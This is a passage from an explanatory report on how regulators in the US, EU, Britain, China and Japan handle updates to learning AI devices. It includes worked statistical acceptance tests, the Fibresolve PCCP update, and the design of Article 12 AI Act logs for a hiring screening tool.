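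If the software finds 276 bleeds in 300 patients, p is 0.92 and the bound is (0.9200 + 0.0064 − 0.0314) / 1.0128, or 88.4%, so the version passes. If it finds 92 bleeds in 100 patients, p is the same but the bound is (0.9200 + 0.0192 − 0.0565) / 1.0384, or 85.0%, so the version fails. The smaller test doesn't rule out a true sensitivity below 88% with enough confidence.

| Patients with a bleed | Lower bound if the software finds 92% | Fewest bleeds it must find to pass | Chance of passing if the true sensitivity is 92% |
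| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 85.0% | 95 | about 18% |
| 300 | 88.4% | 276 | about 55% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 901 | about 99% |

With 300 patients, the version barely passes; it would have failed if it had found only 275 bleeds. A model that truly finds 92% of bleeds would fail this test almost half the time. The company should therefore choose the number of patients before it writes the rule, and count only patients who have a bleed. If one emergency scan in ten shows a bleed, the company needs about 3,000 scans to find 300 patients with bleeds.

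The rule also needs to account for repeated attempts. A model whose true sensitivity is exactly 88% has about a 2% chance of passing on 300 patients. If the company trained twelve such models and tested each on a fresh set of patients, the chance that at least one would pass would rise to about 18%. Reusing one test set causes a different problem, because engineers gradually learn what it contains. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this. A record of every attempt, including the failures, would let a reviewer judge whether a model passed by luck.

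Finally, the plan should set a limit on specificity similar to the one on sensitivity, because software that raised an alert on every scan would find every bleed but be useless. The plan should also require separate checks for important groups of patients.

### Assessing the combined effect

In the impact assessment, the maker compares the device with and without each change, describes the benefits and risks, including unintended bias, and explains how the planned tests will control those risks. It must also consider how the changes affect each other and their combined effect if it makes them all. For example, the brain-scan company might plan to retrain the model and also accept images from a new scanner. Each change could pass its own test, but the retrained model could still perform badly on the new scanner's images.

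The FDA extends this to the device's other software and hardware. When it covers update procedures, it also asks whether makers need to test the software together with other devices that use its output. Such testing would partly address the problem of the hospital risk score that feeds other vendors' systems, but only if the maker knows which systems those are.

### Labels and records for each update

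The FDA recommends that the labelling, which includes the instructions for use, state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised PCCP. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it, the device's current performance and how users will learn of changes. It should not describe changes the maker hasn't yet made. If it states that a change is in place when it isn't, the device may count as misbranded. The public summary of the authorisation should also outline the plan, though the maker can keep trade secrets out of both the labelling and the summary.

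A PCCP does not reduce the evidence that a change requires. The protocol is meant to ensure that the maker still produces the information it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, and keeps it in its own quality system. For each update, a maker that follows the guidance would need records of at least the following:

- the new version, the planned change it implements and the version of the PCCP that allows it;
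- the training, tuning and test data, and their relation to earlier data;
- the test results against the original and the previous version, including any failures and their causes;
- the review and approval of the change;
- the new labelling and the notice to users;
- for a site-specific change, the sites that received it and the local conditions that justified it.

If a device's label must carry a unique device identifier, each new version or model also needs a new identifier. The FDA planned to replace most of the quality rules that the guidance cites with the international standard ISO 13485 from 2 February 2026. The agency called the two sets of requirements substantially similar.

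If the maker later submits an application for another change, it should summarise the updates it has made under the plan. The FDA does not intend to review again whether those updates were adequate, so the maker's own files may be the only place to check them in detail.

Those files may still not contain every model. To test its fifth update, the brain-scan company needs the original version and the fourth update. The guidance does not expressly call for keeping the second or third in working order, so a complaint about a scan that the second update analyzed could raise the same problem as the screening tool's deleted March model.

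### When the maker departs from the plan

A change is consistent with the plan only if the plan lists it and the maker follows the protocol. In the FDA's example of the ventilator software, the maker retrains the software as the plan allows but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The maker therefore needs a new submission, even though the plan lists the change.

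In general, a device that departs from its authorised plan counts as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell across state lines. The FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or a court injunction. A maker can decide not to make a planned change, or submit a new application for it instead, without departing from the plan.

Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that under the final guidance, only an "unresolvable" test failure prevents a release. If the maker investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file, it may test again. The investigation record is then the only evidence that the maker had a legitimate reason to retest and did not just keep testing until it got a pass.

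A maker generally needs a new submission to change the plan itself, too. A shorter form of the 510(k) may be enough to revise an existing plan, but a maker cannot use it to get a first one. If the FDA and the maker can't agree on a plan during review, the agency may authorise the device if the maker withdraws the plan.

### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve provides a published example of such an update. The software analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 through the De Novo route, with a PCCP. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. The paper lists IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, among its author affiliations.

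The first version used only the scan. The second version adds another model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). It then combines the two models' results. If any of the added information is missing, the software uses the first version. Adding these inputs is close to the FDA's example of a limited new input.

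The team tested both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres, of whom 83 had the disease. Specialists had established each diagnosis together, and surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of patients. The plan required the new version to meet the original device's targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. The new version also had to be non-inferior to the old one with a margin of 10 percentage points, meaning the confidence interval for the difference had to exclude a loss of 10 points or more.

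| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity, 83 patients with the disease | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity, 217 patients without it | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version passed. The lower Wilson bounds on its sensitivity and specificity, 34.4% and 83.0%, are also above the two fixed targets. The evidence that it is better than the first version is much weaker. Both intervals for the change include zero, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the improvement modest and not statistically significant. On the thin-slice scans the product is intended for, sensitivity rose from 55.0% to 57.5%, or one more patient out of 40. Among patients whose lung function was still good, both versions found only 11.8% of cases.

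A margin of 10 points is wide for a product that finds 41% of cases, so the fixed targets were an important second safeguard. The 300 patients came from the study that had supported the first version's authorisation. Reusing them makes the comparison between versions precise, but the team acknowledges that it is not a new, independent validation. A maker that tested each new version on the same patients would learn less each time about how the product performs on other patients.

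The totals also leave out some changes for individual patients. The two versions gave different answers for 10 of the 300 patients. Version 2 was right about six more patients overall, so it must have corrected eight earlier answers and introduced two new errors.

The fallback creates another record-keeping problem. In the study's test of "version 2", version 1 produced the results for 29 patients because they had no lung-function measurement. To show which model assessed a patient, a hospital log would need to record whether the software used the fallback, as well as the product's version number.

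### Planned revision or continual learning

The FDA had authorised 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, including a record 295 that year, according to a vendor's press release, PR Urgent's *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026). The slightly later total from Afdideh and colleagues is consistent with this. A comparable total for devices with PCCPs does not seem to be readily available, but a researcher could compile one from the FDA's authorisation letters, which name each plan by title and version.

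PCCPs can cover continual learning, whether the term means scheduled retraining or a device changing its own model while in use. Retraining is the FDA guidance's main example of a suitable change. The guidance also expressly covers changes that software implements automatically, which the agency equates with "continuous learning", and it refers to devices that change "continuously as the device adapts to new data during its use".

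The detailed recommendations are harder to reconcile with constant change, and none of the FDA's six hypothetical devices updates its own model. If the brain-scan software adjusted itself after every scan, each adjustment would need accurate labelling, a test on separate data and a comparison with the original. A computer could do much of this. For example, the software might train a candidate model overnight, apply the acceptance rule and install the candidate only if it passed. That seems compatible with the guidance. Software that changed first and checked its performance later would not be, because a change that fails its acceptance criteria must not go into service.

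Practice appears to match the claim more closely than the text does. When the final guidance came out in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were locked, and Afdideh and colleagues still described them as generally locked in October 2026. The headline of Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (August 2026) suggests an exception, but the article's summary doesn't establish that the product installs updates without a person's approval. It describes AI that can evolve without makers having to "restart the bureaucratic clock", which is true of any device with a PCCP. There seems to be no well-documented case of an authorised device that installs updates without a person's approval, though one may exist.

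PCCPs also work best for makers that control their own training. If the brain-scan company built its product on another firm's language model, it could plan tests for any replacement but could not describe how that firm would retrain the model. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept such a plan. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards.

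## Changing a learning medical device in Europe, Britain, China and Japan

The brain-scan company's PCCP has legal effect only in the United States. If the company also sells its software in the EU, Britain, China and Japan, it has to clear each retrained version under their rules. Japan has a route similar to the American one, China applies a statistical test, and the EU and Britain leave most of the decision to the body that certified the device.

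### Approval by a notified body in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR, Regulation (EU) 2017/745) has no separate rule for software that learns, so retraining counts as a change to a certified device like any other. The device's risk class, from I to III, determines how closely an outsider examines the change. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which national authorities agree on how to apply the MDR, assigns class III to software that analyses images to guide acute stroke treatment. The brain-scan software probably belongs in that class too.

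For a class III device, the notified body assesses the technical documentation and issues a certificate for that device. Under section 4.10 of the MDR's Annex IX, the maker then needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety and performance or its conditions of use. The maker tells the notified body what it plans to change, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. If a supplement is enough, the maker can release the new version once the notified body has assessed the change and issued the supplement.

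"Could affect" is a low threshold. Retraining is meant to change performance, so a maker would struggle to argue that new parameters could not affect it. The supplement proves that the notified body approved the change, but the maker's own files have to show what changed. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* matches the MDR's requirements to documents. For a retrained model, these would include software validation reports, an updated risk management file and reports on drift, which describe the model but are not copies of it.

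For most devices in the middle classes, the notified body examines only the files of representative products. Whether a maker needs approval before a particular update then depends more on the notified body's own procedures and its contract with the maker, so two companies with similar software could face different requirements.

The MDR also requires a new device identifier when a software change alters the device's original performance, its safety or the interpretation of data, and lists modified algorithms as an example. Minor revisions such as bug fixes need only a new production identifier. A company that retrained monthly might therefore have to register twelve device identifiers a year. Registering them would be tedious but would give investigators an official list of versions.

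The most detailed official guidance on significant software changes, MDCG 2020-3, covers only devices still sold under certificates that predate the MDR. It treats a changed algorithm as a sign of a significant change, but it is unclear whether new parameters in an otherwise identical model count as a changed algorithm.

Software that updates itself in use is even harder to certify. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, holds that such devices cannot be certified unless the maker takes measures to keep them safely within the validation described in the documentation. Automatic updates within tested limits may therefore be possible, but the maker has to persuade its own notified body.

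### One update under two laws

From 2 August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk duties will also apply to devices such as the brain-scan software. Article 43(4) of the Act exempts pre-determined changes from a new assessment, but the MDR has no matching exemption. If a notified body has assessed the company's plan to retrain every month within fixed limits, and the April version stays within them, that version is not a substantial modification under the AI Act. Its new parameters could still affect performance, so the company may need approval under the MDR. The company could ask the notified body to treat its assessment of the plan as advance approval, but the MDR does not expressly entitle it to this.

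In June 2025 the MDCG and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on applying the two laws together. It explains that a maker can keep a single set of technical documentation and fit the AI Act's quality duties into its existing quality system. However, the guidance can't add an exemption to the MDR, and its application dates have been out of date since the 2026 amendment.

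That amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, left the overlap largely in place. According to the trade association MedTech Europe, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements fully into product laws such as the MDR, but the Council preferred parallel requirements and prevailed. The amendment did remove machinery from the AI Act's direct scope, so legislators had a model for doing the same with medical devices.

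Device makers got a narrower form of relief. A new Article 2(13) of the AI Act requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where makers may skip AI Act duties because a product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission can limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include technical documentation, logging and quality management. This could spare the company a duplicate document. Article 43 is not included, so the company would still have to ask whether each update needs a new assessment under the AI Act.

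The amendment lets notified bodies designated under device law assess AI systems, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026 without a separate designation under the AI Act. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for devices begin, so a maker should ask whether its notified body has applied for the AI Act designation.

The concession for systems already on the market ends when a system's design changes significantly. One part of a recital is stricter and allows further sales only as long as the design "remains unchanged". The design of a model retrained every month might count as changed, but not significantly.

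### The proposal to revise device law

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR and the parallel regulation on laboratory tests. Notified bodies would have to sort changes into three groups: those the maker can make without notifying them, those it can make without their approval, and those that need approval first. Where appropriate, the notified body and the maker would also agree on a predetermined change control plan. Nada Alkhayat, a Commission policy officer, said that these plans were inspired by the AI Act and are meant to make changes to software and AI easier (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*).

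The new rule would be in Annex VII, which sets requirements for notified bodies. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that these bodies would first have to rewrite their procedures, and often their contracts, so makers might wait some time for any relief. The phrase "where appropriate" also leaves room for notified bodies to refuse. A company that wants a plan would do well to draft one and ask for it.

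The proposal would also replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews by notified bodies, in proportion to the device's risk. A device retrained monthly goes through 60 versions in five years, and the notified body can currently review them all together when the certificate is renewed. The new reviews could do this just as well, but only if they compare the current version with the one originally certified.

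The Commission also wants to move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which now includes machinery. Most of the AI Act, including its logging duty and its exemption for pre-determined changes, would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could set AI requirements under device law instead. The change plan agreed with the notified body would become the main way to avoid repeated approvals, so the vague wording of the provision on these plans would matter more.

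As of early December 2026, none of this appears to be law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text but made some changes. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final version.

### China's test of significance

Although China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), bars devices from learning in use, a maker can retrain a locked model itself and release a new version. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains how the NMPA classifies the change:

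- If the maker changes the algorithm, the change is normally major and needs a new submission.
- If the maker only adds training data, the change is major when performance differs from the last registered version by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise it is minor, and the maker handles it in its own quality system.

Comparing each version with the last registered one guards against small losses that add up, but statistical significance depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the change. Suppose the company tests the registered version and the new version on separate sets of n patients with a bleed. If the two versions find proportions p₁ and p₂, and p is their average, the usual test statistic is

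z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/n).

A difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For a rise from 90% to 91%, p is 0.905, and solving for n gives 1.96² × 2 × 0.905 × 0.095 / 0.01², or about 6,600 patients in each set.

| Patients with a bleed in each set | Rise from 90% to 91% | Smallest fall from 90% that counts as major |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | minor (p-value 0.68) | about 5.3 points |
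| 1,000 | minor (0.45) | about 2.8 points |
| 3,000 | minor (0.19) | about 1.6 points |
| 7,000 | major (0.04) | about 1.0 point |

With 7,000 patients in each set, a one-point improvement requires a new submission. But if each set has only 300, a new version can find 255 bleeds where the registered version found 270, a five-point loss of sensitivity, and the change still counts as minor. A maker that wants to avoid submissions therefore has a reason to run small tests, which are the most likely to miss a real decline.

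A fixed margin would reverse this incentive. If the company had to show that the new version had lost less than 3 points, and both versions found 90% of bleeds, it would fail with 300 patients in each set, where the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±4.8 points, but pass with 1,000, where the interval would be about ±2.6 points.

Testing both versions on the same patients raises a different problem, because only the patients on whom the versions disagree affect the p-value. Suppose a new version finds ten more bleeds among 1,000 patients. If it corrected 12 misses and introduced 2, the p-value is about 0.01 and the change is major. If it corrected 35 and introduced 25, the p-value is about 0.2 and the change is minor, even though it altered the result for 60 patients instead of 14.

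Monthly testing produces false alarms. If twelve versions in a year all perform exactly as well as the registered one, there is about a 46% chance that at least one will look significantly different, assuming the tests are independent.

Chinese reviewers may deal with some of this, for example by asking for a minimum test size. The NMPA also encourages testing by an independent laboratory on certified data that the maker can't see. These tests are optional, but if the laboratory used the same data for every version, the maker could no longer choose a convenient test size.

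For a minor change, the only proof is in the maker's quality system. The NMPA requires makers to keep the whole development process traceable and reproducible, and to back up every dataset. These backups may not be enough to recreate an old model, because training involves chance and the same data and code can produce a different one. Outsiders can check little of this. The paper compared the NMPA's public review summary of a breast ultrasound product with a seven-item checklist, and the summary met six items but did not disclose the traceability analysis.

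### Britain and the joint principles

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implement the EU directives that the MDR replaced. Northern Ireland follows the MDR. The 2002 rules have no route for approving future changes in advance. A maker that uses an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, must tell it about planned substantial changes to the quality system or product range. For the highest-risk devices, the maker needs further approval for design changes that could affect compliance.

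The older rules put much software in the lowest class, where the maker declares compliance itself, so no outsider approves a retrained version and the maker's own file is the only record. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE marking, so the brain-scan company could sell its EU-certified version there and rely on the notified body's decisions.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been planning reforms for several years. It calls its work on adaptive AI Project Ship of Theseus, after the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship once every plank has been replaced. The agency intends to introduce change plans, but no British law appears to put them into effect yet.

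In the meantime, makers have a set of principles to work from. As Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues report in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025), the FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada published five guiding principles for change plans in 2023:

- **Focused and bounded.** The plan covers specific changes within the device's original purpose. It explains how the maker will test them, and how it will stop or reverse a change that fails.
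- **Risk-based.** Risk management shapes the plan from the start and takes account of the combined effect of the changes.
- **Evidence-based.** The maker keeps showing that the benefits outweigh the risks, using methods that suit the level of risk.
- **Transparent.** Users and others learn what data the maker used and how the device performs before and after a change.
- **Total product lifecycle perspective.** The maker uses its quality system and monitoring to keep the plan sound for as long as the device is in use.

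The principles are not binding, and they set no limit on how far performance may fall. The first principle affects record-keeping because a maker can reverse a failed change only if it still has a working copy of the previous version. Even in the United States, few AI devices had a change plan at first. Carvalho and colleagues count 15 among the 1,016 that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024.

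### Confirmed change plans in Japan

Japan has had a legal route for planned changes, called IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), since an amendment to its Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act took effect in September 2020. Without IDATEN, a maker needs a partial change approval before it alters the approved content of a device. If the change is minor, the maker instead notifies the authorities afterwards.

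Under IDATEN, the maker submits a plan of future changes and the authorities confirm it. The maker then sends a notice a set number of days before making one of those changes. The authorities can stop the change if it does not follow the plan.

In Japan the authorities receive a dated notice of every planned change, so an investigator can check the maker's version history against an outside record. The notice is the main difference from the American system, where the evidence for an update may stay in the maker's files. The notice period also makes the Japanese route much better suited to scheduled retraining than to software that adjusts itself after every scan.

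### One monthly update in every market

Suppose the brain-scan company now retrains its model every month, under a confirmed plan in Japan and a PCCP that allows this. The April version has the same architecture but new parameters. It finds 91% of bleeds, compared with 90% for the version the regulators first assessed.

| Market | Before the April version reaches patients | Main proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
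| United States | The version passes the tests in the PCCP. | Test results and internal approval in the maker's files |
| EU | The notified body approves the change. | Supplement to the certificate |
| Great Britain | The approved body agrees if its approval is necessary, or the maker relies on its EU certificate. | The approved body's decision, the EU supplement or the maker's own file |
| China | The maker compares the version with the last registered one and submits it if the difference is significant. | The comparison in the maker's files, or a new registration |
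| Japan | The maker sends a notice under its confirmed plan and waits for the set period. | The confirmed plan and the dated notice |

A larger test makes it easier for the April version to pass in the United States but can make the update a major change in China. The company's American acceptance rule requires a lower confidence bound above 88%. If the company tests each version on 300 patients with a bleed, the April version detects the bleed in 273, three too few to pass, although China would treat the change as minor. With 1,000 patients, the version passes and the change is still minor. With 7,000, it passes by a wider margin, but China would treat the change as major.

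Because of approval times, hospitals in different countries also run different versions at the same time. If the notified body takes three months to approve each update, then on 10 May a hospital in Boston uses the May version while one in Munich uses the February version, and the same scan could raise an alert in one hospital but not the other. The company could reduce the backlog by submitting only every third version in Europe, but the two hospitals would still run different software for much of the year.

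The company's change records therefore need to show when each version entered service in each country, and on what legal basis. Its deletion schedule also has to follow the slowest market. If the company deleted the February parameters when the March version replaced them in Boston, it would destroy a model that Munich was due to start using in May.

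## Choosing which events to log

A release history can show when each version of the brain-scan software entered service in Boston or Munich, but not which version analyzed a particular patient's scan. Showing that requires a log written at the time of the analysis, and Article 12 of the AI Act lets the provider decide most of what the log contains.

### Article 12 clause by clause

In the Future of Life Institute's edition, paragraph 1 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The software has to write the entries, so a recruiter's notes would not count, although a recruiter's click can be an event. The paragraph covers the ability to record events, and other articles cover keeping the logs.

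Unless an update is a substantial modification, the April version of the screening tool is legally the same system as the March version, and its "lifetime" continues. The log should therefore continue across the update without a break. If each release started a new log that nobody could join to the last one, the company would have twelve short logs a year and arguably none that covers the system's lifetime.

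Paragraph 2 requires a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- (a) identifying situations that may result in the system presenting a risk or in a substantial modification;
- (b) the provider's post-market monitoring;
- (c) the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

Paragraph 3 sets minimum contents, but only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The logs of these systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This list covers one part of the system state, the reference database, but not the version of the matching model. If the maker retrained that model between May and June, the same face could match in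 one month and not in the other, and the four items would not show why. The logs also would not have to include faces that the system wrongly failed to match.

Article 12 lists no minimum for any other high-risk system, including the screening tool. *Record-Keeping*, an online engineering guide to the Act, advises providers to decide what to record based on the risk assessment and the intended purpose.

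### Logging signs of a substantial modification

Purpose (a) is the hardest to meet for a system that learns. A log can record that the tool installed new parameters at 06:00, but whether this was a substantial modification depends on what the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment and on whether the change affects compliance. The running tool normally has no information about either. For this purpose, Article 12 requires the log to record only events that help someone identify a situation that *may* result in a substantial modification, and a person has to interpret them.

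The words "may result in" also refer to events that come before a change. By the time the tool records that it has installed new parameters, the change has already happened. Earlier signs appear in the training data and the tests. A tool that updates itself is trained and tested within the running system, but monthly retraining takes place on the company's own computers. On a narrow reading, Article 12 covers only the running tool, so the log of a tool retrained monthly could show little more than a new version number. AESIA's *Guía de registros* (2025), a non-binding guide from the Spanish AI supervisory agency, gives some support to a broader reading. It describes a log as a file on the system's behaviour and performance "during its training or use in production" (in translation). The broader reading seems safer to follow, since a provider that retrains a model needs the training and test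 records for its change history anyway.

Learning can also change the data against which a log compares new inputs. Suppose the tool records an alert whenever a CV looks unlike those in its training data. A new vocational certificate becomes popular, and 8% of CVs trigger the alert. After the next retraining, the training data include such CVs, and the share falls to 1%. An auditor reading the log would conclude that a temporary problem had gone away, even though applicants are still sending the new kind of CV. If the company had also compared each CV with the training data of the assessed baseline, the share would have stayed at 8%, a sign that the tool was now ranking applications unlike those in the original assessment. At least some alerts should use the assessed baseline for comparison, because the legal test for a substantial modification starts from it.

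A gradual decline causes a similar difficulty, because no single event marks it. In the earlier example, each of the five 1.5-point losses would produce an unremarkable entry. An update entry should therefore give the difference from the assessed baseline as well as from the previous version.

*Record-Keeping* proposes a workable order for choosing events. The provider first sets out the purpose, the conditions of use and the planned changes. It then identifies situations that could lead to a risk or a substantial modification, decides which conditions to check, and defines what to log for each. It builds the logs and the reporting last. Starting from the planned changes helps because an engineer can't program a tool to detect a substantial modification directly, but can program it to flag any update that isn't in the change plan.

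### Content left to standards

The EU generally leaves this sort of detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply once the European Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. On logging, it asks for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12" and names no further content. The request is more specific about accuracy. It defines the term and asks for ways to choose, declare and measure it. Its general part tells the standards bodies to focus on the particular hazards of high-risk systems, including those that continue to learn after release, but does not explain what this means for logs.

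Two draft standards are meant to fill the gap. The international bodies ISO and IEC are preparing ISO/IEC 24970, on logging for AI systems in general. A joint CEN and CENELEC committee is preparing prEN 18229-1, which refers to the international standard for some of its requirements. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical specification, and the European one adds the link to the AI Act that can support a presumption of compliance.

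As of early December 2026, neither standard appears to be final. Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final draft stage, and the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, still lists a final draft. The European draft is at an earlier stage. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), it went to national standards bodies for comment, a step called enquiry, on 28 May 2026.

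Neither draft appears to have been cited in the Official Journal. The Commission did cite EN 18286 in October, but that standard is about quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its entry into force to 14 October. A provider therefore can't yet rely on a standard for a presumption that its logs comply.

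The timetable is tight. The European Commission set a deadline of 31 August 2025, about ten weeks after it adopted the request, and the request expires on 28 February 2027. prEN 18229-1 is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, three months after the request expires. The Commission replaced an earlier request in 2025, partly because of delays, and could replace this one too. Even if the standards bodies publish on time, a provider of a hiring tool would have only about six months to adapt its logs before the duty applies on 2 December 2027.

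Outsiders also find the work hard to follow because they can read the opening pages of each draft for free but must buy the full text. The European Ombudsman addresses this concern in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### What the European draft adds

The European draft defines an event broadly, as a change in any kind of state or in a set of circumstances. Under a note to the definition, an expected change that does not occur is also an event. If the May version of the screening tool fails its tests and the April version stays in service, the failure to update therefore belongs in the log.

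The draft limits "presenting a risk" to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as discrimination against a group of applicants, but includes risks that the provider did not identify before release. A log designed only around known hazards could miss the unidentified ones.

The definition of traceability is less suited to learning systems. For Article 12, CEN-CENELEC explains it as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it worked "in conformity with the version placed on the market" and within its intended purpose. That comparison is clear for a locked model, but if a provider retrains a tool monthly, the first version may have been out of service for years. The phrase could be read to include planned changes that the conformity assessment covered, which would fit the rest of the Act,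 but the definition does not expressly include them. If each log entry identifies the running version, and the update entries show how that version differs from the assessed baseline, the provider can show whether the system conformed under either reading.

Two clauses seem to be directly about learning systems: 5.3.2, "Continual reassessment of events to log", and 5.5.4, "Events indicating potential substantial modifications". The free preview contains only their titles, so a provider would have to buy the draft to see what they require, and the text may still change after the enquiry. The word "potential" fits the view that a log should contain signs of a substantial modification, while people decide whether one has occurred in the legal sense. In the contents list, clause 5.5.4 starts on the same page as the clauses before and after it, so it can't be long, whereas the provisions on remote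 biometric identification take up about three pages.

The provider decides how much traceability a system needs, using a table of questions about possible harm. The first question is whether any harm would be irreversible. For a hiring tool, the answer is arguably yes, because an employer can seldom reopen a job it has filled. Under the draft, that answer affects how long to keep the log.

### What the international draft adds

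An event list needs reassessment partly because developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and what is relevant can shift as users' needs and operating conditions change. Both points come from the introduction to ISO/IEC 24970, as it appears in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which predates the final draft. According to the introduction, it is also often unclear whether AI systems can adapt their own logging or whether people have to reconfigure it. For a system that learns, people should probably keep control of the logging, because otherwise the same process that changed the results could also change the evidence about them.

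Under the draft, providers use risk to decide which events to detect, which detected events are relevant and which relevant events to log. They must explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation, along with any limits due to privacy, memory or processing power. According to the draft, logging costs money and can slow a system down.

It groups the events that trigger a log entry under normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The headings include outlier inputs, unwanted bias, model drift and the development of machine learning models "for auditability purposes". None expressly refers to installing an update or returning to an earlier version.

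The draft's clause on recording events also covers only the first half of the AI Act's purpose (a). It requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system, but does not mention substantial modification, presumably because that is a term of EU law. Similarly, AESIA's guide quotes Article 12 in full and has sections on risk situations, post-market monitoring and human oversight, but has no heading on substantial modification. A provider that designed its log from either document alone could easily leave out the events that show how the system has changed.

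Version identifiers are also easy to overlook. The international draft lists a time, a source identifier, an event code, the recorded data and a severity level as examples of what an entry can include. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the draft by the German technology association VDE, mentions error details, time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. A source or component identifier shows which part of the system produced an entry, but the March and April models could both appear as "ranking model", so the provider should add the version.

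### An event list for the screening tool

The list below applies this to the screening tool, using invented entries dated 2028. Many events serve more than one purpose, and the last column gives the main one.

| Event | Sample entry | Main purpose under Article 12(2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | 14 March, 10:42. CV 88213, version 2028.03, cut-off 67, score 41, not shortlisted. | (c) The employer can check how the tool treats applicants. |
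| Human override | 15 March, 09:10. CV 88190, version 2028.03, score 58. Recruiter 14 shortlisted it because the tool had missed relevant experience. | (b) The provider learns where the tool makes mistakes. |
| Failed update test | 1 May, 02:00. Version 2028.05 reached 89.4% accuracy (limit: 90%). Version 2028.04 stays in service. | (b) The provider can see that retraining no longer gives the expected performance. |
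| Data admitted to or rejected from training | 20 May, 22:00. For version 2028.06: 212,000 applications admitted, 9,000 rejected, of which 7,800 for gaps in the work history. | (a) A different mix of data may lead to a substantial modification. |
| Parameter update | 1 June, 06:00. Version 2028.06 replaced 2028.04 under entry 1 of the change plan. Accuracy 91.0%: 1.0 point below the assessed baseline and 0.4 below the previous version. | (a) The provider can check whether the change was planned and within its limits. |
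| Threshold change | 6 June, 11:30. Employer's administrator lowered the cut-off from 67 to 60 (permitted range: 58 to 70). | (a) A value outside the range could be a substantial modification. |
| Rollback | 11 June, 16:20. Version 2028.04 replaced 2028.06 because accuracy for applicants over 50 was 4 points below its baseline (limit: 3). The provider will review 2,310 CVs. | (a) The system may have presented a risk to a group of applicants. |

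The entry on training data shows why it matters to log rejected data. A rule that drops applications with gaps in the work history would remove many parents who took time off to care for children, though it may look like ordinary data cleaning. The next model would then learn less about such applicants. If the company logged only the admitted data, nobody could see this from the log.

The tool should also record which CVs recruiters open. If they overrule it on 20 CVs in a month, the override rate is 5% if they read 400 low-ranked CVs but 80% if they read only 25. A month without overrides may just mean that recruiters have stopped checking.

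Threshold changes happen on the employer's side, and the provider may never hear of them. If the configuration screen automatically logged every new value and the provider could see the log, the provider would at least learn of changes made there.

Storage costs are no reason to leave out the rarer events. An employer with 60,000 applications a year would have 60,000 decision entries and perhaps a few thousand overrides. The other five kinds of event would probably add fewer than fifty entries, but those would contain most of the information about how the system changed. A tool that updated itself after every CV would instead have as many updates as decisions. Its provider could number every update automatically, test the current version against the assessed baseline at fixed intervals, such as every 1,000 updates, and log each result.

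The company should also log changes to what it records. If it stopped recording unusual CVs in July and didn't log that change, an auditor might take the lack of alerts in August as a sign that nothing was wrong.

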